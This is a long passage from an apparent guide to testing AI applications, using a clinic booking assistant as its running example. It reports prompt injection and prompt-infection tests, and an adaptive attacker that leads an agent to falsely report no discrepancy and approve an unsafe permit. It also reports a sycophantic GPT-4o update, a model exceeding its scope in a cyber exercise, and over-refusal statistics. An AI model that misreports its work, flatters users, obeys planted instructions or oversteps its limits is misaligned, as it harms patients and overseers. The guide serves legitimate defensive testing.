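- **Prompt infection:** one model passes on a planted instruction and the next obeys it. A hidden line in a letter might look suspicious to the booking model if it read the letter itself, but not in a summary from another part of the same system. The firm can hide a harmless instruction in some letters, such as to add the word "heron" to the booking note, and see how far it travels.
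- **Semantic drift:** meaning changes a little at each step. "Within two weeks" becomes "soon" in the summary, and the patient gets an appointment in six weeks. The firm can compare the final booking with the original letter.
- **Data leakage:** each model withholds what it should, but their outputs together reveal a secret. One might disclose that a patient has an appointment on Tuesday at ten, and another that the clinic sees only HIV patients on Tuesday mornings. A tester has to read both answers side by side to notice.

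Bisconti and colleagues also warn that a supervising model can share the faults of the model it supervises. If the booking model makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of every 1,000 bookings and the checker misses 10% of dangerous mistakes at random, about one gets through. If the checker is the same model and misreads the same letters, all 10 could get through. The firm can measure this by collecting mistakes the booking model has made and counting how many the checker catches. Invented mistakes would be a weaker test, since they may not be the kind that both models miss.

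## Testing with real users and the real task

The clinic's firm can run every test described so far without involving patients. It writes the requests itself, includes the facts that matter and reads each answer to the end. Real patients may leave out a symptom that would have changed the answer, take "within two weeks" to mean "no hurry", or follow a bad suggestion because the assistant sounded sure of it. A patient with a cough might return to the assistant four times in six weeks and get a sensible reply each time, while nobody notices that the cough is getting worse. Another might need something the firm never thought to test, such as a way to reach the clinic without a car.

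An application can fail in all these ways even if its model answers test questions well. Some of the best evidence comes from medical advice, a common use of chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults reported using AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

### The Oxford experiment

In the 2026 study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home and decide what to do about it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

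The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
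|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under about 48% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The control group's 48% is calculated from the published odds. Its members' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users had named one, the control group's share would be about 48%, though the true figures are a little lower. So using a chatbot made people no better at choosing the right care and worse at identifying what might be wrong.

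The models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario, which accounts for 26 points of the fall. At least another 34 points were lost because people left the relevant condition out of their final answers after a model had mentioned it. More medical knowledge could not have prevented this second loss, but a model that explained itself better might have.

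The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

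Some users also trusted the chatbot for poor reasons, for example because it "seemed pretty confident". Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done no better. A firm that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the chatbot was working well.

Testing the models on exam questions would also have been misleading. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from a standard medical test. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

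The participants were acting, which limits what the experiment can show about real patients. Someone in pain knows more about their pain than a written scenario contains, but may also be frightened and in a hurry.

### Newer models and other users

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now very old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether the people using them would benefit.

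Several 2026 tests used newer models but no human users, so they can't settle this. They also show mixed progress. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the right level of urgency for 42.9% of 112 messages, compared with 42.0% for GPT-4o. Both recognised all 28 emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that models' scores changed when the researchers replaced exam-style questions with natural patient messages, so even without a human user, a model's score depends on how the tester writes the question.

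The most encouraging evidence from real users is in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini through the Fitbit app, and randomly assigned 13,917 people who reported their own symptoms to one of five versions with different prompts. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was 27.57% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the top five.

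This suggests that builders could recover some of the symptoms the Oxford participants left out by changing the prompt, without waiting for a better model. The finding doesn't contradict the Oxford result, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list of diagnoses, not what users understood or did next. They also had no group without a chatbot, and could check the diagnosis only for the 1,228 people (9%) who reported one from a clinician.

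The agent's diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians given the same conversations, but the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians could question a simulated patient, and they diagnosed 48% of 60 difficult cases. The models diagnosed 27% and needed more turns than the physicians.

The user's training also matters. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students presumably knew which facts to give the model and which suggestions to ignore. A builder therefore needs to test with the kind of people who will use its application, because a clinic's receptionists might do well with an assistant that confuses the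 patients.

### What companies learned in Singapore

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, began a pilot that matched 17 organisations running AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Nobody had the right test data ready, so people and AI systems had to create it for each application.

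Sixteen of the 17 applications in the pilot were already live, according to AI Verify Foundation, although seven were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most also had a person in the loop, which makes the results less relevant to an assistant that books appointments by itself.

Resaro, one of the testing firms, found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on how the prompt was structured and the field the model was used in. Resaro has a commercial interest in showing that testing is needed, but its finding is consistent with the experiments on prompts and retrieved documents.

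AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes two kinds of test on Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts, and Guardrails AI ran about 100 simulated conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base. Guardrails AI used separate automated judges for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal, which needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their verdicts matched what the airport wanted. Partway through, the team changed its priorities because of recurring patterns in the simulated conversations. It also had to set its own standard for good enough performance, because there is no accepted standard of robustness for a public chatbot.

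The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The foundation also says that taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval, so customers shouldn't treat it as a certificate.

#### SEEK's job-matching feature

One of the 30 was a feature on JobStreet, a job site run by the company SEEK. When a job seeker opens an advertisement, the feature compares their profile with the role, explains how well they fit and suggests how to stand out. SEEK and AIDX, a testing firm in Singapore, chose the risks from what could go wrong in hiring:

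| Risk | How AIDX tested for it |
|---|---|
| False or inconsistent claims about a candidate | Checked each claim against the profile, and compared results for 100 invented candidates with those for 900 reworded profiles |
| Harmful content or leaked personal data | Put harmful requests in the profile's summary and had a judge model score how far the feature complied |
| Hidden instructions | Put ten kinds of attack in the profile |
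| Bias | Copied profiles and changed details such as race, gender or a former employer's prestige, using about 5,000 profiles in all |

SEEK paired the invented candidates with real job advertisements, ran them through the feature and sent the results to AIDX for scoring. AIDX's staff checked samples of the profiles and the judge's verdicts by hand. The bias tests didn't cover age, nationality, marital status or disability.

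The testers found that strict safeguards made the feature less useful by pushing it towards neutral, passive answers. When a profile contained harmful text, the feature often kept matching the candidate to the job. AIDX saw this as a lack of judgement, though a builder should arguably want the feature to ignore a planted instruction and continue with the task. AIDX also warned that a crash or time-out can look like a refusal, so testers shouldn't score either as a safe answer.

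SEEK and AIDX published these lessons without scores or a list of changes to the feature, so outsiders can't tell how well the feature performed or whether testing improved it. Another case in the programme shows why changes need retesting. Knovel Engineering tested a voicebot that plays a patient so that medical students at Nanyang Technological University can practise interviews. The school's fixes made the voicebot better at resisting planted instructions, but its handling of English and Chinese became less stable after the updates.

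The JobStreet tests also used invented candidates rather than real job seekers. SEEK worried that false explanations would lead people to apply for unsuitable jobs or put them off suitable ones, but the tests could measure only the explanations, not how people responded to them. To measure the harm, SEEK would have to show the explanations to some real job seekers and not to others, then compare which jobs they applied for and how many interviews they got.

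The work took AIDX 40 working days and SEEK four. AIDX spent 15 of its days building the test data, and SEEK could presumably reuse much of that data when it changes the model.

### Written cases and simulated patients

The clinic's firm needs to test the assistant before patients use it. It can begin with cases written by someone who knows the work, perhaps a nurse who writes 50 messages and the right response to each. Some messages should be deliberately incomplete. *CARE-Bench* describes a vague first message to which the best reply may be a question. If the patient then reports weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care, but if they only skipped a meal and soon recovered, brief advice might be enough.

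Written cases are easy to repeat and have agreed answers, but they cover only what the nurse thought of. Real conversations can fill some of the gaps. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of about 11,000 health conversations with chatbots, found that people often ask for the same information repeatedly and may leave out context without meaning to. The firm could replay its old booking conversations, but the recorded patients can't answer questions the new assistant asks.

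A firm can test whether its medical assistant asks for the information it needs by having it talk to a simulated patient, a second language model that has been given a patient's details. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), nearly all the models failed to cover the simulated patient's medical history properly in more than 90% of consultations. A fault that common will almost certainly affect real patients too, and it matters because doctors rely on the history to make a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history led doctors to the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

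Simulated patients are not very useful for predicting how often real ones will succeed. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people. The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

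The researchers then checked whether the simulation at least predicted which scenarios people would find hard. They fitted a straight line to the scores, where a slope of 1 would mean that scenarios 10 points apart in the simulation were also 10 points apart among people. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

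This simulated patient was an old model following a short prompt, so better ones may do better. But *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) warns that the choice of conversations used to train a simulated user may affect both how it behaves and what testers conclude about the assistant. The firm should use simulated patients to find faults, but shouldn't quote their success rate as a forecast.

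### A limited trial

Next, the firm should watch people use the assistant. It can start by copying the Oxford design, asking volunteers to act out the nurse's cases on a practice calendar, where a mistake harms nobody. Afterwards, the firm should ask them what they think the assistant told them to do. Thirty volunteers are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but their answers will probably reveal any instruction that many people misread.

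If that goes well, the firm can offer the assistant to a few hundred real patients, with a receptionist confirming every booking before it takes effect. The trial needs a comparison group, such as patients who book by phone. Bean and colleagues needed one to find that people did just as well with a search engine. The firm can also compare versions of the assistant. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three assistants that differed only in their system prompt, each used by a different group of people preparing for a medical visit.

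A trial this small can easily miss rare harm. Suppose 500 patients use the assistant and none comes to serious harm. The highest failure rate p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is given by:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

If the firm then sells the assistant to enough clinics that it handles 20,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 120 serious failures a month. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't establish that.

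The trial should also last long enough for patients to come back. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients with a diary for recording each day's chatbot conversation, what the doctor had said and how the two sets of advice differed. Six weeks of similar diaries from twenty patients might be enough to reveal a worsening cough that would not show in any single conversation.

### Monitoring after release

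Only monitoring the released product can reveal rare failures and unexpected uses, because earlier tests have too few users. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions with a public symptom checker. The logs recorded what care the tool recommended, how many questions it asked and what users said they intended to do next.

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly measured what people intended to do, which isn't always what they do. The clinic can observe behaviour more easily than most, because its calendar and records show whether a patient turned up and whether they needed urgent care before the appointment. It should also count abandoned conversations, because completed sessions leave out patients who give up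 halfway.

If the assistant books a patient with chest pain for next Thursday, the software will log a successful booking. Someone with medical training has to read a sample of conversations to catch such mistakes, and their time is scarce. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), on a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, suggests automatically sending cases with low confidence scores to a person. This uses an expert's time well, but it would miss a wrong booking with a high confidence score. The clinic's nurse should also read some conversations picked at random, especially in the first weeks, when the firm knows least about how patients will use the assistant.

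## Testing again when the model or the threats change

The firm learns more about the clinic's assistant every week after it goes live. When the model's maker releases a better model or announces that it will stop offering the old one, switching may take a single line of code, and the firm can keep the same prompt, leaflets and calendar connection. But it tested all of them with the old model, so some of what it learned may not be true of the new one.

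### Better overall, worse in places

New models usually do better on safety tests than the ones they replace, but they can do worse in the areas where a particular application is exposed. Anthropic's upgrade from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026 looks good for the clinic at first. The new model matched or beat the old one on every reported test of prompt injection, and Anthropic found it much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data.

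The system card also lists results that got worse. When tested as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and with "dual-use" tasks, which could serve either attack or defence. Both results may have come from the model being more willing to help in general, which a security company might welcome.

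In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on tracking and surveillance. Switching to the newer model could therefore make a clinic's booking assistant less safe. Hardly anyone will ask it for help with a biological weapon, but a violent former partner might well use it to find out where a patient will be on a particular day.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* compared an older and a newer version in two model families, and found that both got safer by very different amounts. On a subset of the scenarios, a judge model also recorded whether each agent made progress on its task and whether it refused when a safe way to help was available. There were 224 runs for each model:

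| Model | Acted unsafely | Refused despite a safe option | Completed the task at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.5% | 6.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 45.1% | 9.8% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 2.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 6.7% | 42.4% |

Both newer models got more work done and acted unsafely less often, but they also over-refused more. The newer DeepSeek model had 11 fewer unsafe runs out of 224 and ten more over-refusals. The totals don't show how many runs got worse, which a builder would want to know. A net fall of 11 could mean that 11 runs improved and none got worse, or that 40 improved and 29 got worse.

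The newer Gemini model may also fail later in a conversation. The researchers analysed ten unsafe runs from each version. The older model first did something unsafe within two turns in nine of its runs, and the newer model in none. They warn that these counts don't represent the models' overall failure rates, and the two sets of runs may involve different risks. Still, a firm that stopped its test conversations after two turns would have missed all ten of the newer model's failures.

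### Corrections that don't reach every application

When a new model is worse than the last one at something, its maker may correct the problem in its own product without changing the model. Fable 5, released in June 2026, shares its weights with Mythos 5, which had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But Anthropic found that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it could improve on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on them in training future models.

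This correction, like Anthropic's change for disordered eating in Opus 5, doesn't reach applications that use the model through the programming interface with their own prompts. If the clinic's firm moved to Fable 5 and kept its old prompt, its patients would get the decline without the correction. The firm could easily miss this if it first tried the new model on claude.ai, where it would see the corrected behaviour.

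The firm could add instructions like those on claude.ai to its own prompt, but it would have to test them alongside the prompt's instruction to stick to appointments.

Safeguards can differ between the two routes as well. If a request to Fable 5 triggers one of the new classifiers, for instance by touching on biology, Anthropic's own apps pass it to an Opus model and tell the user. The programming interface doesn't do this by default. The firm therefore has to decide what its app should do if a patient's question about an infection triggers the biology classifier, and test that the patient doesn't get an empty chat window.

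Anthropic revised the Fable 5 system card two days after launch because it had changed how one of these safeguards behaved. That safeguard concerned the development of advanced AI models and would hardly affect a clinic, but the change shows that a builder's test results can go out of date even when no new model is released.

The firm's existing prompt may also cause trouble, because builders often add lines to correct a particular model's faults. *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks developers to retest their effort settings, which control how much work the model puts into a task, and to reconsider lines in chat prompts that tell Claude to think carefully.

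Anthropic's guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, covers other differences from Opus 5, including how the model handles unattended tasks and text that users paste into their messages. Pasted text matters to the clinic because patients will copy emails and letters into the chat. Despite the good results on prompt injection, the Opus 5.5 system card warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The firm should test the assistant by pasting in a few letters that contain planted instructions.

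### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A maker can also miss a decline. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update after three days.

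OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

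The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

More of the same tests would not have helped, because none of them checked for the fault. Asking more users might have made matters worse, since people tend to like being agreed with. A patient who writes that his chest pain must be just stress may be pleased when the assistant agrees and books him a routine appointment. The clinic's firm can add test cases like this one, in which a patient proposes something unwise and expects approval. It should also treat an experienced tester's vague unease as a reason to wait, even when every score has gone up.

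### Why a set of tests goes out of date

Even a firm that never changes its model has to update its tests, because attackers improve. If it repeats the same test every month, it could keep seeing an attack success rate of 0% until someone hijacks its assistant with an attack that wasn't in the test. And if two versions of a model both pass every case, the firm can't tell which would withstand a better attack.

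#### Attackers who respond

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* uses a model as an adaptive attacker. The model plays an outside user and reads the conversation so far before writing each message, so it can exploit what the agent has just said, which a prewritten attack can't do. It presses the agent to continue if the agent pauses to check something, and pushes for the next step if the agent has already broken a rule.

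In one run, an agent had to update a building permit. A summary stated that the building had passed every inspection, but the original records showed that the fire-safety inspection was still pending. The attacker first urged the agent to rely on the summary, but the agent looked up the records, which revealed the problem. The attacker then asked it not to turn this into a full review, and the agent wrote that it had found no discrepancy. In the third message, the attacker used that false statement to argue that the agent should update the permit now. The agent updated it, approving the building while the fire-safety inspection was still pending.

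A tester with a fixed script could have sent the first message and recorded a pass, because the agent responded by checking the records. At the clinic, a tester could attack by hand for an afternoon, trying to get another patient's appointment time and changing tactics after each reply.

Giving the attacker more turns also exposed more failures. The researchers ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The share rose most, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in tasks where small errors build up over many steps. It did not change in scenarios that tested whether an agent drifted from its original goal.

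#### Abilities that open new harms

An old model may pass a safety test only because it isn't capable of the unsafe behavior. Suppose the clinic's assistant operates the calendar through its on-screen interface, and the firm has tested it to confirm that it never opens the administrator's page. The old model may have passed because it couldn't find the page. A more capable model might find it within seconds when a patient asks for something the ordinary page doesn't allow.

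A model's abilities can change a lot from one version to the next. Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Sonnet 5.5 was also about as good as Opus 5 at cybersecurity tasks, so Anthropic made it the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards and fallbacks like those on its most capable models.

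A company that had built a coding assistant on Sonnet 5 would need to run at least two new tests before moving to Sonnet 5.5. It should check whether customers could use the assistant to attack other people's software, and whether the new safeguards block ordinary requests, such as fixing a login page. Anthropic also reports that the model's alignment scores improved, but those scores don't measure either of these things.

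A model's new abilities can make the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did in such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

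The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The test also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release, so the result is a poor guide to how a booking assistant would behave. But before the clinic's firm tests a more capable model on its practice calendar, it should make sure the calendar can't send text messages to real patients.

Discoveries like this can change the assessment of models already in use. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A builder who reads only the system card published at launch would miss later findings about the same model.

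### How to carry out an upgrade

The clinic's firm can plan the change of model in six steps:

1. Record the exact version of the old model, along with its prompt, settings, documents and tools.
2. Run the same test cases on the old and new models, changing nothing else.
3. Read every case that the old model passed and the new one failed.
4. Adjust the prompt and settings to suit the new model, then run all the cases again.
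5. Add new attacks and tests for new abilities, and run them on both models.
6. Release the new version to a small share of patients first, and keep the old one ready.

Recording the version can be hard because a maker may change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some suppliers offer a fixed version alongside a name that always refers to the latest one. The firm should use the fixed version, or the model could change without anyone at the clinic deciding to upgrade.

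Running the test cases with the old prompt before adjusting it shows the effect of the new model alone. Otherwise, an improved prompt might hide a decline in the model, which would reappear when somebody later edited the prompt.

#### Thirty fixes and twelve new failures

Imagine that the firm runs 1,000 cases on both models and gets these results:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
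| **Old model passes** | 928 | 12 |
| **Old model fails** | 30 | 30 |

The old model passed 940 cases and the new one passed 958, so the pass rate rose from 94.0% to 95.8%. The new model passed 30 cases that the old one had failed, but failed 12 that the old one had passed.

Only the 42 cases that changed can show which model is better on this set. If neither model were better overall, each of these cases would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, would be:

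2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 12)] / 2^42 ≈ 0.008

Here C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 42. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. A probability of 0.8% is good evidence that the new model is better on these cases. If the firm had tested each model on a different set of 1,000 cases, the same pass rates would have been weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

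*ForesightSafety-SAGE* used the McNemar test to compare the four-turn and ten-turn limits. Unsafe runs rose from 78 to 89 with the longer limit (p = 0.035). The only split that fits both the net change of 11 and that p-value is 17 runs becoming unsafe and six becoming safe. The overall percentages don't show these six improvements.

The firm can't decide whether to release the new model from the 0.8% alone. Perhaps 25 of the fixes are harmless requests that the old model refused, and each refusal meant a short phone call for a receptionist. If three of the 12 new failures disclose another patient's appointment, the upgrade isn't acceptable yet. The firm should decide before the test which failures will stop a release regardless of the number of fixes, because it will be tempted to excuse them once it sees the better pass rate.

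Some of the 42 changes will be down to chance. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cases are borderline, so that either model fails each of them 20% of the time. The probability that the old model passes such a case and the new one fails it is:

0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

The probability of the reverse is the same, so these cases would produce about eight false fixes and eight false new failures. That would leave 22 real fixes and four real new failures. To tell the real changes from the false ones, the firm can run each changed case ten more times on both models. A borderline case will fail about twice on each model, while a case that is a real new failure will fail much more often on the new model. If a borderline case discloses a patient's appointment, the firm needs to repair it whichever model is running.

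A person should also read the new failures, because the judge model may have misread them. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, individual human labels matched the judge's verdicts 78.1% of the time and matched each other only slightly more often (80.0%), so some of these cases are hard for anyone to judge. Reading 12 conversations takes an hour or two, and it is worth doing to learn what the new model does wrong.

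If the firm then rewrites the prompt until all 12 cases pass, it will know only that the prompt works on those 12. It should write several variations of each case, with different names, symptoms and wording, and set some aside to test the finished prompt.

#### Refreshing the attacks

The firm should keep its old test cases and put new ones in a separate set, because only the old cases let it compare results across several upgrades. It can find new cases in its own logs, recently published attacks and the maker's list of changes. It also needs cases for anything the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

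Comparing an old model with a new one requires testing both on the new attacks. A new model that fails 8% of this year's attacks may still be safer than an old one that failed 3% of last year's, because the old model might fail 20% of this year's. Anthropic also adds tests as its models change. For example, it relied partly on a new benchmark when it reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

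#### Release in stages, with a way back

A staged release limits the harm from anything the tests missed. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and the new model has a fault that affects one in 200, a full release would affect about 100 patients in the first month. If the firm gives the new model only 5% of the conversations, about five patients would be affected. The chance that the fault would turn up at least once in those 1,000 conversations is:

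1 − (1 − 0.005)^1,000 ≈ 99.3%

A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing, so the firm should increase the new model's share gradually and keep checking. The firm also has to recognise the fault when it appears. The small group of users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic model liked it, so the clinic's nurse should read some of the new model's conversations, regardless of how patients rate them.

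To be able to go back to the old model, the firm has to keep the model's name, prompt and settings, any fine-tuned weights, and software that can still read bookings and notes saved by the new version. It should practise the switch once before the release and ask how long the supplier will keep offering the old model. If the supplier is about to retire it, the firm may have to hand the bookings to the receptionists for a few days instead.

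While OpenAI prepared to withdraw the GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which was a quicker way to reduce the harm. It started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The clinic's firm could similarly stop the assistant from cancelling appointments while it investigates.

Switching back won't undo what the new model has already done. A patient it booked for the wrong week will still turn up that week, so the firm should log which version handled each conversation. The receptionists will then know which patients to call.

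## How much testing a safer model saves, and who must do the rest

Testing every upgrade this carefully takes time, and the clinic's firm wants to know how much of the work the maker's tests could replace. It can calculate this once it decides how rare a failure must be. Suppose it wants to be reasonably sure that when somebody asks about another patient's appointment, the assistant wrongly discloses it less than once in 1,000 times.

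### What a clean run of tests proves

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

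The rule is the general form of the equation used earlier for the trial with 500 patients, (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the firm needs 3,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures.

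The firm must run just as many tests with a safer model, but it is more likely to pass them all. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, compared with 74% for one with a rate of 0.01%.

The limit is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations. A manager who applied the 1% limit from 300 clean tests to 20,000 requests would predict 200 failures, and might abandon an assistant that would have failed only twice. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means using whatever is already known about the risk. For the clinic's firm, that includes the maker's tests.

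### Discounting the maker's tests

Medical researchers often want to use an old trial to help interpret a new one, without pretending that the two are the same. One method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, it raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data would be at each possible failure rate) to a power between 0 and 1. Calling that power w:

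prior(p) ∝ starting prior(p) × [likelihood of the old data at p]^w

The researchers ignore the old data when w is 0 and count it as fully as their own when w is 1. When w is between 0 and 1, an old dataset of N results counts as roughly w × N new ones, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026).

The calculation is easy when nobody has seen a failure. If the maker ran m clean tests and the builder ran n, then with a starting prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the combined result is proportional to:

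(1 − p)^(n + w × m)

The rule of three then gives a limit of about 3/(n + w × m). If the maker ran 3,000 clean tests and the firm needs a limit of 0.1%, these are the tests the firm has to run itself:

| w | The maker's 3,000 tests count as | Tests the firm must run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

The saving depends almost entirely on w, which represents how closely the maker's configuration and test cases resemble the firm's and does not depend on how safe the model is. If two models have each passed 3,000 tests, the newer and safer one saves the firm no more work than the older one. Few makers report no failures, and the failures they do report carry over at the same discount as their successes.

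#### Choosing w

According to *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022), researchers usually either set the discount in advance using expert opinion or base it on how much the old and new data conflict. The second method is flawed for a common class of statistical models. Shen (2023) proves in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that the estimated discount for these models converges to zero if the two datasets differ at all, and doesn't converge to one even if they are fully compatible.

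Clean tests help even less in choosing w. An application that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, so a clean run can't show that the maker's failure rate of below 0.1% still holds.

The firm therefore has to argue for a value of w for each kind of failure, and it should do so before seeing its own results. A value near 1 is reasonable if the weights are unchanged, the maker tested the same failure, and nothing the firm has added could plausibly affect it. A middling value needs a track record. For example, the firm could defend 0.5 if it had built five earlier applications and its own failure rates had been close to the maker's each time. After fine-tuning, w should start near zero, because nobody can yet predict how far a particular model will drift. For disclosed appointments, the firm has no w to choose, because the maker never ran that test.

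Even a small w can give the maker too much credit. At a w of 0.1, 30,000 clean tests by the maker would count as 3,000, and the firm would need none of its own. But the extra 27,000 tests don't measure the effect of the firm's fine-tuning, so the firm should also cap the total credit, perhaps at 300 tests.

The number of tests needed also depends on the method. *From priors to performance* describes a mixture, in which the analyst gives some weight to a prior built from the old data and the rest to a vague one, then updates the weights with the new data. If the firm gives each prior half the weight and counts the maker's 3,000 clean tests in full in the first, it would need about 130 new clean tests to reach the 0.1% limit, compared with 2,700 for a power prior with w at 0.1.

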